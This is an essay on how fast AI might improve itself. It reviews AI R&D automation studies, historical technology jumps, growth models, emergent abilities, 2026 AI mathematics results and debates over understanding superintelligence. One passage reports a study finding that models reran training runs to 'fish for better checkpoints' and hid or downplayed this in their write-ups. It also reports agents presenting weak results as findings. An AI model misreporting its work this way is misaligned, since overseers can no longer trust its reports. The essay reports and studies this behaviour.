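The problems also gave unusually quick feedback, since scoring typically took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers fell by about half for the two models they tried, although the drop might be due to chance with so few problems. Full-sized research also uses many chips at once, and an advantage on one chip might not carry over.

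Jaffe and Sherburn ran two further experiments on the computing bottleneck. In the first, they made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It then seemed to need about 28 per cent less chip time and cost 53 per cent more, but the uncertainty was large enough that the extra thought may not have helped at all. In the second, they asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, because a researcher who can accurately predict a result does not need to run the experiment. The best models had closed half the gap in accuracy between simply guessing that the score would stay the same and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of that gap by October 2030.

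Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. None of the human experts' submissions met this standard either, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that AI cannot invent methods. Most of the human submissions combined published methods, as the better AI submissions did.

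*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that did require invention. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and told them to develop a new post-training method. It compared the results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but Epoch lowered the figure to 15 per cent because Sol's method slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

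Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method during training, still failed to match it.

The misleading reports affect speed as well as trust, because if people have to check every result, research can go no faster than they can read. A takeoff within hours would leave no time for these checks, so the AI would need to judge its own work accurately, which these models did not do. However, the test used only one human method, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

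Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The team also included Narayanan, Kapoor's co-author on *AI as Normal Technology*. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers, gave each to an AI agent and asked the papers' authors to grade what it wrote. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional GPU credit.

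The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and reported weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the $3,000 unspent. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

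Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and companies have since released stronger models. But the agents had six days, which is longer than Vinge's 100 hours, and they ran out of good ideas long before the time was up. An AI that could go from human level to superintelligence in 100 hours should find it easy to write a single conference paper.

### From mathematics to AI research

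Evidence from inside a company is more favourable to rapid progress. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

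Outsiders cannot fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

At double the pace, twelve months of progress still takes six, which is far from a takeoff within hours. The larger claims depend on the acceleration compounding. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The measured speed-up is consistent with these forecasts, but also with a single gain that levels off. One estimate of the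 pace cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but a second estimate a year later would help a great deal.

According to Patel, one reason to expect compounding is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. Both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

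Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or found new fields. He replies that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a method produces better models, while mathematicians want to understand their subject. Working through thousands of possible methods would therefore be more useful to AI companies than working through conjectures is to mathematicians.

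This comparison is a good argument that AI could do much of the research, but a weaker argument that it could do so quickly. A computer can check a finished formal proof quickly, but a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and the company can find out only by paying for the large run.

Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) addresses a related criticism from Cindy Wu, who argued that the hard part is defining a good measure of progress, since an AI may raise its score without becoming more capable. Patel suggests several measures that would be hard to game, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. The first is already the basis of language model training. The others are good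 tests of general ability, but they would be slower to run, which matters if the aim is to finish a round within hours.

Wu also said that improving the data is most of the work. Patel cites a study he commissioned of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Patel argues that machine-learning researchers can do this without expertise in other subjects, so AIs that do research could do it too.

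Another reader said that AI performed much worse in his job than Patel's essay implied. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot be his video editor. He expects AI that is narrowly good at AI research to produce AI that is good at everything else.

His forecast is much slower than Vinge's hard takeoff. He expects one year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects superintelligence by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Fitting those six years of progress into 100 hours would require more than 500 times the original pace. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a similar range of opinion on whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance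 at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 per cent. Even those who expect a fast transition now mostly debate timescales of months and years.

### Chess in four hours

The best-known example of an AI mastering something within hours dates from December 2017. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games to study. It began with random moves, played against itself and learned from the results. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs in the world. In nine hours it played about 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

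AlphaZero could learn chess in four hours because the rules of the game are a perfect simulator. They specify every legal move and who has won, so a computer can play a complete game in seconds, and what it learns applies to every real game. AlphaZero never had to wait for an opponent or a laboratory result. DeepMind also used about 5,000 specialised chips to play many games at once, so those four hours involved a huge amount of computing.

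AI research has no perfect simulator. The only way to be certain how well a training method works in a very large model is to train one. Small experiments are an approximate simulator, and so are the predictions that Jaffe and Sherburn tested. Some research tasks are closer to chess. For example, an AI rewriting code to run faster can time the new version and check its output within minutes.

AlphaZero's four hours of training also don't include the years people spent developing its learning method. The program became much better at chess without redesigning that method or getting any better at building chess programs. For a takeoff to happen in hours, the design work would have to go that fast as well.

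Superintelligence would also need skills without fixed rules, such as negotiating a treaty or running a hospital. If an AI can learn these only by practising them, it can learn only as fast as the people and materials involved allow. Patel's main reply is that learning methods carry over between subjects. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, but it also proved good at generating images. A very efficient learner might therefore need little practice, but it would probably still need some.

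### What could still take hours

Post-training enhancements are the most plausible route. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected enhancements were equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective computing power. An AI that found and tested one a day could add four in 100 hours. If each gave a fivefold gain and their effects multiplied, the total gain would be 625-fold, nearly the jump from one GPT model to the next. This calculation assumes a great deal, because the estimate covers selected examples and the benefits of several enhancements might overlap. Forethought expects the gains to diminish eventually, after which training time would again limit the pace of progress.

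A much more efficient way of learning could also remove the wait for training. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match the best human experts might need 10²⁹ computing operations to train, while a human brain uses about 10²⁴ to learn what it knows. If that AI discovered a method as efficient as the brain's, training would need 100,000 times less computation, and a 90-day run would take about 78 seconds on the same computers, ignoring practical delays. Training time would then set almost no lower limit on the doubling time, and many rounds could happen in one afternoon.

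Nobody knows whether such a method would work on present-day chips, or whether researchers would find it all at once. If they found it through a series of small gains, training would get shorter over several years, and people could watch it happen. For a takeoff within hours, most of the gain would have to come from one discovery, and the AI would have to test that discovery without a long training run using the old method.

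The third route, Yudkowsky's, is to run an existing program on far more computers. This also needs no training run, but developers have already made most of the easy gains from adding computers.

A company could test the first route directly by giving its best model 100 hours and most of the company's computers to improve itself, without allowing any new full training run. Independent evaluators would then compare the old and new versions on tasks that neither had seen. TasteVal and Epoch's test did not measure this, because the models in both had to improve something other than themselves. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the gain was growing, and how fast.

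The company would also need good containment, because a positive result would mean the takeoff had begun. If the gains stayed small from one model to the next, a takeoff within hours would have to come from a single large discovery, which this test could not predict.

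## How often does progress jump?

If a takeoff within hours would need one very large discovery, it helps to know how often a single invention has put a technology far ahead of its trend. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for such cases in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the firing rate of guns (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

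### Jumps in past technology

They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. For every new record, they extended the earlier trend, as a straight line or an exponential curve, and worked out how long it would have taken to reach the new level.

Explosives are the most dramatic example. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times its power. On these rounded figures, explosive power had been doubling every 500 years, and at that rate it would have taken more than 5,000 years to reach the nuclear level. Linear growth would have taken about three million years. The jump is huge on either trend, but its size depends heavily on which one you choose.

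Grace counted ten of what she called large, robust discontinuities, events that each made more than a century of progress at the earlier rate and fell clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend. Another five robust discontinuities each made between ten and a hundred years of progress. A further 48 events departed from the best guess by at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too noisy or too short for that to mean much.

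Several of the largest jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, but none of that progress affected the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles, so sixteen years of improvement appeared in the record at once.

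The intercontinental missile brought a similar jump in 1957, cutting the time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to start out extremely fast to go that far, so any missile that could cross the Atlantic was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone following rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this. A jump in one measure can therefore follow years of visible progress in another, which counts against Vinge's comparison of a hard takeoff to an earthquake.

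The steamship *Great Eastern* shows how the size of a jump can depend on the trend it is compared with. The ship seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships' growth had been closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships did not keep growing along it. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

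### What base rate does this support?

Of the 38 trends, 32 per cent had at least one large, robust jump. Many of the trends have long histories, so the average rate was only about one such jump per trend per thousand years. At that rate, a technology has about a 1 per cent chance of a large jump in the next decade.

Jumps look more worrying when measured against progress instead of time. Large, robust jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend. If the chance of a jump depends on the amount of progress rather than the time elapsed, a decade with a century's worth of progress would have about a 10 per cent chance of a large, robust jump. This seems the better measure for a technology moving as fast as AI, though nobody has tested whether the chance of a jump depends on progress in this way.

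Both figures are probably too high for a typical technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that the team mostly examined cases that already looked likely to be discontinuous, and in 2015 AI Impacts offered bounties for suggestions. Grace therefore treats the 32 per cent as an upper bound at best. There are also some reasons to adjust the figures upwards: she found many jumps where nobody had been looking for them, and poor records before 1800 may hide others.

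An invention's fame was a weak predictor of whether it caused a jump in progress. Penicillin produced no jump in any of the measures of syphilis that the team tried, partly because an earlier drug already worked well, though it was very unpleasant to take. After the printing press, the clearest change in book production was a faster growth rate.

How often progress jumps also depends on what is measured. Counting less robust jumps, Grace found an average of 4.6 per trend for single features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for all other measures. For example, even nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same blast. The base rate for AI suddenly transforming the economy should therefore be lower than the base rate for a sudden leap in some benchmark score.

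The two AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the neural network boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend. Computer chess progressed so evenly that a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, superconductors are materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, and the highest temperature at which anyone had observed this rose slowly from about 4 degrees above absolute zero in 1911 to about 23 in 1973. In 1986 physicists found a new family of superconductors, the first of which worked at about 30 degrees, and by 1988 the record was about 125. Grace calls the pattern a quick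 observation that someone should check. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a one-off gain.

### Apes, brains and culture

Human evolution is a much older precedent and has had more influence on the debate. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. Human and chimpanzee brains still differ mainly in size, yet humans decide whether the few African forests where chimpanzees live are cut down.

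Yudkowsky used this history in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as evidence about the returns to intelligence. Natural selection could not keep increasing the pressure on the human brain the way a company can keep adding engineers to a project. If each further gain in ability had required exponentially more pressure, a roughly steady pressure should have produced ever smaller gains. Instead, our ancestors kept getting more capable, and the last stretch of improvement mattered most. Yudkowsky concluded that returns to intelligence do not fall off sharply near the human level, so he saw no reason for an AI's progress to slow there.

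If larger brains were enough to give people power over the rest of nature, that power took a very long time to appear. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for around 300,000 years, but they lived by hunting and gathering until farming began about 12,000 years ago.

The rival explanation, which Hanson pressed in his debate with Yudkowsky, is that human power comes mostly from culture. People copy one another's discoveries and pass them on, so each generation starts with more knowledge than the last. Herrmann, Call and colleagues found some support for this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees overall at problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from a demonstration. Human adults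 easily beat chimpanzees at all of these problems, but they have also had many more years to learn from other people.

Culture does not remove the discontinuity, though. Suppose each generation discovers ten useful things and passes on 90 per cent of everything it knows. Knowledge then levels off at 100 things. If each generation passes on 99 per cent, the limit is 1,000, and if nothing is lost there is no limit. A slight improvement in copying could therefore greatly increase what people know, even if it left them hardly any better at solving problems alone. Some change in the brain was also necessary, because chimpanzees raised in human families do not learn to talk.

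On this account, it is unclear whether AI has a similar jump ahead of it. Language models learn much of humanity's written culture in training, so they may already have gained what our ancestors took hundreds of thousands of years to accumulate. But a program can also copy what it has learned to another program exactly, which people have never been able to do. We have only one example of a species crossing this threshold, and the crossing was abrupt only by the standards of evolution. It is therefore better evidence that small changes can have enormous effects than that those effects come quickly.

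### Growth modes

If accumulated knowledge drove progress, its effect should show up in the long record of world output. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, made the best-known attempt to find steps in that record. He identified three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of about 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. He calculated that each mode multiplied world output a few hundredfold before the next took over, and that each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

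The move to farming made growth about 246 times faster, and the move to industry about 144 times faster. If another transition fell in the same range, the world economy would then double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought his data "weakly" suggested a mode of this kind within a century. However, in the mailing-list post *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) took the present doubling time to be 15 years and estimated the next at between one month and four years. With estimates ranging from nine days to four years, this kind of extrapolation gives little information about how fast the economy would grow.

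The argument rests on only two transitions. A doubling time of 6.3 years implies growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, several times what economists usually measure, and the older figures are even less reliable. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built an elaborate model of long-run growth doubted that "fancy math" gives more insight than a verbal argument, because the data are so bad.

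Hanson's explanation of why some transitions are more abrupt than others may be more useful than his dates. In his model, the shift to farming was sharp because farming mostly replaced hunting, while the shift to industry was smoother because industry worked alongside farming. By the same logic, an AI economy that could run without human workers would arrive more abruptly than one that still needed them.

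### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The same long history can also be drawn without any steps. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a single curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. In billions, it is

N = 179 / τ^0.99

where *τ* is the number of years left until late 2026. The curve follows from assuming that more people, by cooperating and inventing, make further growth easier, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to the population. This is almost exactly the *p* = 2 case of the growth equation, like Solomonoff's ever faster computers. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining, and at the end of 2026 the population becomes infinite.

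| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | A little over 8 billion |

The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the population scientist Joel Cohen, who explains that the day was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculated date had a margin of five and a half years either way. That period has not yet ended, but no conceivable baby boom could return the population to the curve.

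The formula failed because people chose to have fewer children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper proposing the formula came out, and that the birth rate has since roughly halved. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Sandberg's earlier date for the break, about 1970, is compatible with this because the growth rate left the curve about two decades before the total population visibly did.

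Even without that choice, biology would have kept the population from following the formula. By 2016 the formula required the population to double every five years or so, and by the end of 2025 every six months, which is less time than a pregnancy. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* makes the milder claim that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would need radical changes in how people have children, but adds that machines able to replace human labour might escape this constraint. A company can copy a trained model in minutes, so the failure of von Foerster's curve is weak evidence that a population of AI workers would hit a similar limit. It is much better evidence that a forecast can closely fit two thousand years of data and still fail when the cause behind the trend changes.

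Von Foerster probably knew this. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never expected the event and thought social or ecological limits would keep the population in check.

Newer estimates of past population also somewhat weaken the case for a smooth curve. Yakovenko, in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted estimates going back to 10,000 BC and found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years. Growth then gradually sped up, and accelerated again around 1700. This pattern fits neither a single hyperbola nor a series of distinct steps. Long-run history can therefore support the view that the pace of growth changes greatly, but it is not enough to determine whether such a change is sudden or gradual.

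### When the measure makes the jump

AI researchers have much better data but have still argued over whether it shows jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks at which small models failed completely and larger ones suddenly did well. GPT-3 models, for example, got almost no three-digit additions right until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

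Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often created the jump. The usual test of arithmetic gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Suppose the correct answer has ten digits and a model's chance of getting any one of them wrong halves every year, from 40% to 20% to 10%. If the errors are independent, the share of answers marked correct rises from under 1% to about 11% and then to about 35%.

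| Year | Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 6% |
| 2 | 88% | 26% |
| 3 | 94% | 52% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% |

The model improves at a steady pace, but a researcher who looks only at whole answers sees no ability to calculate in year 0 and reliable arithmetic soon afterwards. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. On a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent cases of emergence came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods. The researchers could also make emergence appear in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

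The jumps still matter, because some answers, such as a bank balance or a proof, must be entirely correct to be useful. But partial credit can give warning of a jump, since someone who tracks the number of correct digits can estimate when whole answers will start to come out right. This may not always work. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even with smoother scoring.

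### Thirty-two problems in six months

Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest recent candidate for a jump. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem on the list.

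The jump in solved problems came mostly from AI rather than from people getting better at mathematics. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes djbinder's count for a longer list of 300 problems, 95 of which were solved in 2026. AI systems, or people working with them, solved 88, and people alone solved seven. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs, made up only about a fifth of AI's results on this list, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

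By AI Impacts' method, the top-100 count rose as much in half a year as it would have in at least 34 years at its earlier rate. Djbinder's extrapolation gives about 25 years. Either figure makes this a moderate discontinuity by Grace's standard, under which a large one requires 100 years, although the wave may not be over. The annualized rate rose from less than one problem a year to 64.

Much of this looks like the Atlantic crossing again. A list of open problems contains only what people have failed to solve, so an AI can improve for years without solving any of them. In July 2025, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This was enormous progress, but it added nothing to the count of open problems solved. Once AI passed the human frontier, problems that had been open for decades came within reach together. Looking at famous problems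 may also exaggerate the contrast between human and AI progress. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* warns that people may remember especially hard problems better, which would make human progress look unusually slow.

The number of results can also jump because more problems are attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and in October released results on 372 of them, 63 per cent of which it presented as full solutions. Each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. A mathematician who succeeded with 9 per cent of problems might finish a handful in a career, while a company can try the whole list at once. If a model's success rate rises from 0.1 to 9 per cent while the number of attempts grows from 40 to 4,000, the expected number of results rises 9,000-fold,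 from 0.04 to 360. Greater ability accounts for a factor of 90 and more attempts for a factor of 100.

Other measures show much smaller changes. The tracker *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that the resolved share of a large collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős has risen from 35.5 to 47.2 per cent since its first snapshot. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was about twice that pace. TasteVal found faster gains in efficiency but not in final scores. Several of these measures are consistent with faster progress, but none shows a change close to sixtyfold.

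However, smooth measures can hide real breaks. If an index averages forty tests and a model goes from 0 to 100 on one of them, the index rises by only 2.5 points. The indices above also mostly cover software and AI research, so a break confined to mathematics might not appear in them. The most reasonable reading is that general ability has been rising quickly without an obvious jump, and that in mathematics it crossed a threshold that brought a great many results within reach.

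The effects outside mathematics have so far been smaller than one would expect from the count, and such a jump could happen without noticeably affecting a country's economy. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he has no doubt that some of the ideas will lead to practical uses once people understand them.

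The pace may not last either. Like Hanson, Davies (2026, *mathematics and compounding*) separates a one-off gain from continuing growth, since an AI that replaces every lawyer by 2030 cannot replace them all again in 2031. He expects the same in mathematics, where finding good new problems is the hardest part. At the recent rate, the other 68 problems on djbinder's list would be solved in about 13 months. After that, the count can grow only if people or machines supply new problems worth solving, and nobody has yet measured how quickly AI can do that.

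## Could humans understand a superintelligence?

AI systems have now produced hundreds of mathematical results that few people have absorbed. These results are the first real evidence on Vinge's claim that people could not understand superhuman minds even with the results in front of them. The systems are not superintelligent, since they are still worse than people at many ordinary jobs, but they have begun to produce mathematics faster than people can absorb it.

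Understanding a superintelligence could mean understanding its experiences, its goals, its methods or its results. Its experiences, if it has any, may be the hardest to grasp, but this has little to do with intelligence, since the same problem arises with less intelligent animals. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that knowing all about a bat's brain would not tell people how echolocation feels to the bat. Bostrom argued in his 1998 comment on Vinge that if a superintelligence filled the universe with pleasure, people might be unable to imagine that pleasure but could still predict much of what the superintelligence did.

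Vinge also expected stranger minds that would merge and split. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies, he compared them to companies and to bacteria, which exchange genes across what we call species. Anyone who thinks of a self as one lasting thing would find it hard to imagine being such a mind, but Vinge described what it would do in a single paragraph.

A goal can be much simpler than the mind that pursues it. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Anyone can understand that goal, though it might be hard to discover that a machine had it.

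Understanding a machine's results is also different from understanding its methods. A driver can see that a satnav has brought her home without knowing how it searched the map. Most of the dispute since 1998 has been about methods.

### The goldfish and its critics

In 1998, Hanson paraphrased Vinge as saying that posthumans will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. A goldfish may learn that a hand above the bowl means food, but it could not be taught to understand money. The analogy assumes that all minds fall on one scale and that none can understand a mind far enough above it. Vinge noted that people had usually doubted whether machines could match human minds, but that his commentators in 1998 objected most often to the claim that posthumans would be incomprehensible.

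Hanson rejected the single scale. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. People are general systems, so a cleverer mind would differ from us less than we differ from goldfish. Hanson allowed that understanding the most competitive new minds might require concepts nobody has developed yet. But he saw little reason to think people could not develop those concepts or learn them from someone else, and he noted how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in just a few years.

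He also said that some very stupid computer programs can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. This example supports his case less than it seems to, because a program can store an explanation and apply it correctly without understanding why it is true.

Damien Sullivan thought the universe behaved like a complicated clock, perhaps with some randomness, and that people can carry out any calculation a computer can if they have enough time and paper. He argued that a superhuman mind would therefore differ from ours as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. The larger computer has about 4,000 times as much memory, but it is the same kind of machine. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan saw no evidence of such a gap between us and a superhuman mind.

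He accepted that a superhuman mind might have our most advanced theorems built in, find them as obvious as we find counting, and so be able to explore further truths much faster than we can. But he thought a broad-minded person with enough time and data could still follow it. He added the corollary that "'I' may never know if I'm wrong."

Hal Finney pointed out that insects cope with people fairly well, but he also thought they were a poor comparison for humans facing a superintelligence. Insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans is poor evidence about whether humans, who do understand things, could understand a superintelligence. Coping is also a low standard, since a cockroach can thrive in a kitchen without understanding it.

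Vinge admitted that he did "not have any killer argument" against Hanson. He gave reasons for his intuition, several of which relied on comparing superhuman minds to distributed computer systems.

His partial retreat is to a superhuman mind whose conscious part is not much deeper than a human's. People could talk to such a mind easily, but it might be unable to explain its own conclusions, just as a chess master often sees a good move at a glance and struggles to say where the idea came from. If the reasons lay in millions of small correlations that the conscious part never saw, the mind could not explain them even if it were willing to.

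### Universal explainers and closed minds

The physicist David Deutsch developed the universality argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation that any being could. Limits of speed and memory remain, but people can overcome them with computers or by improving their own brains. Deutsch argues that to believe in a limit that no such help could remove is to claim that part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

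The philosopher Colin McGinn had defended the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. Rats are closed to some things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to some things that people can. McGinn saw no reason to think people were an exception. He thought we are probably closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, because neither introspecting on our experiences nor observing brains shows us what connects the two.

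McGinn's account exposes a gap in Deutsch's argument. Rats cannot understand arithmetic, but that does not make it supernatural, so something could have an explanation that humans cannot understand. Deutsch can reply that people, unlike rats, are universal explainers, so the failures of rats provide no evidence about us. The disagreement is therefore about whether the threshold people have already crossed is the only one or whether there are higher ones.

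Computing offers some support for a single threshold. Given enough memory and time, any machine that meets a few modest requirements can compute whatever any other known computer can. Adding parts makes it faster but does not let it compute anything new. If understanding is a kind of computation, as Deutsch believes, the same may be true of minds.

But running a program is not obviously the same as understanding what it does. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. The man carries out the whole computation without understanding the conversation. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's reasoning by hand might be in the same position. Critics of Searle reply that the man and the rule book together might understand Chinese, but even then the man himself would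 not. Sullivan's argument therefore establishes that people could reproduce the reasoning, but it needs a further step to show that they would understand it.

A long record of failure also doesn't prove that people are incapable of finding an answer. The Riemann hypothesis went unproven for 167 years. If a problem that old turns out to be solvable with ideas people already had, then they failed because it was difficult, and the same could be true of consciousness.

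### Explanations longer than a lifetime

Even if Deutsch is right, people could remain ignorant of a great deal. A reader might understand every page of a proof that is too long to finish in a lifetime. Someone who absorbs ten pages of difficult mathematics a day would need 100 days for a 1,000-page proof, 27 years for 100,000 pages and 274 years for a million.

Some explanations have to be long. In arithmetic, no formula can take the length of any provable statement and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could find out whether any given statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit, and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can do this. Even if you allow a million pages for every symbol in the statement, some provable statements will need longer proofs.

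Greater intelligence could not overcome this, because the length of the shortest proof depends on the statement and the axioms. Kurt Gödel pointed out the same year that new axioms can sometimes make a proof far shorter, but people would need a reason to trust the new axioms. The theorem concerns extreme cases and does not show that any question people care about is one of them.

Even a program far short of superintelligence can produce a proof too long for a person to read. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a conventional program to settle whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. The proof of impossibility took up 200 terabytes, mostly separate cases. People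 know exactly how the program worked and can state the result in a sentence, but nobody can read the whole proof.

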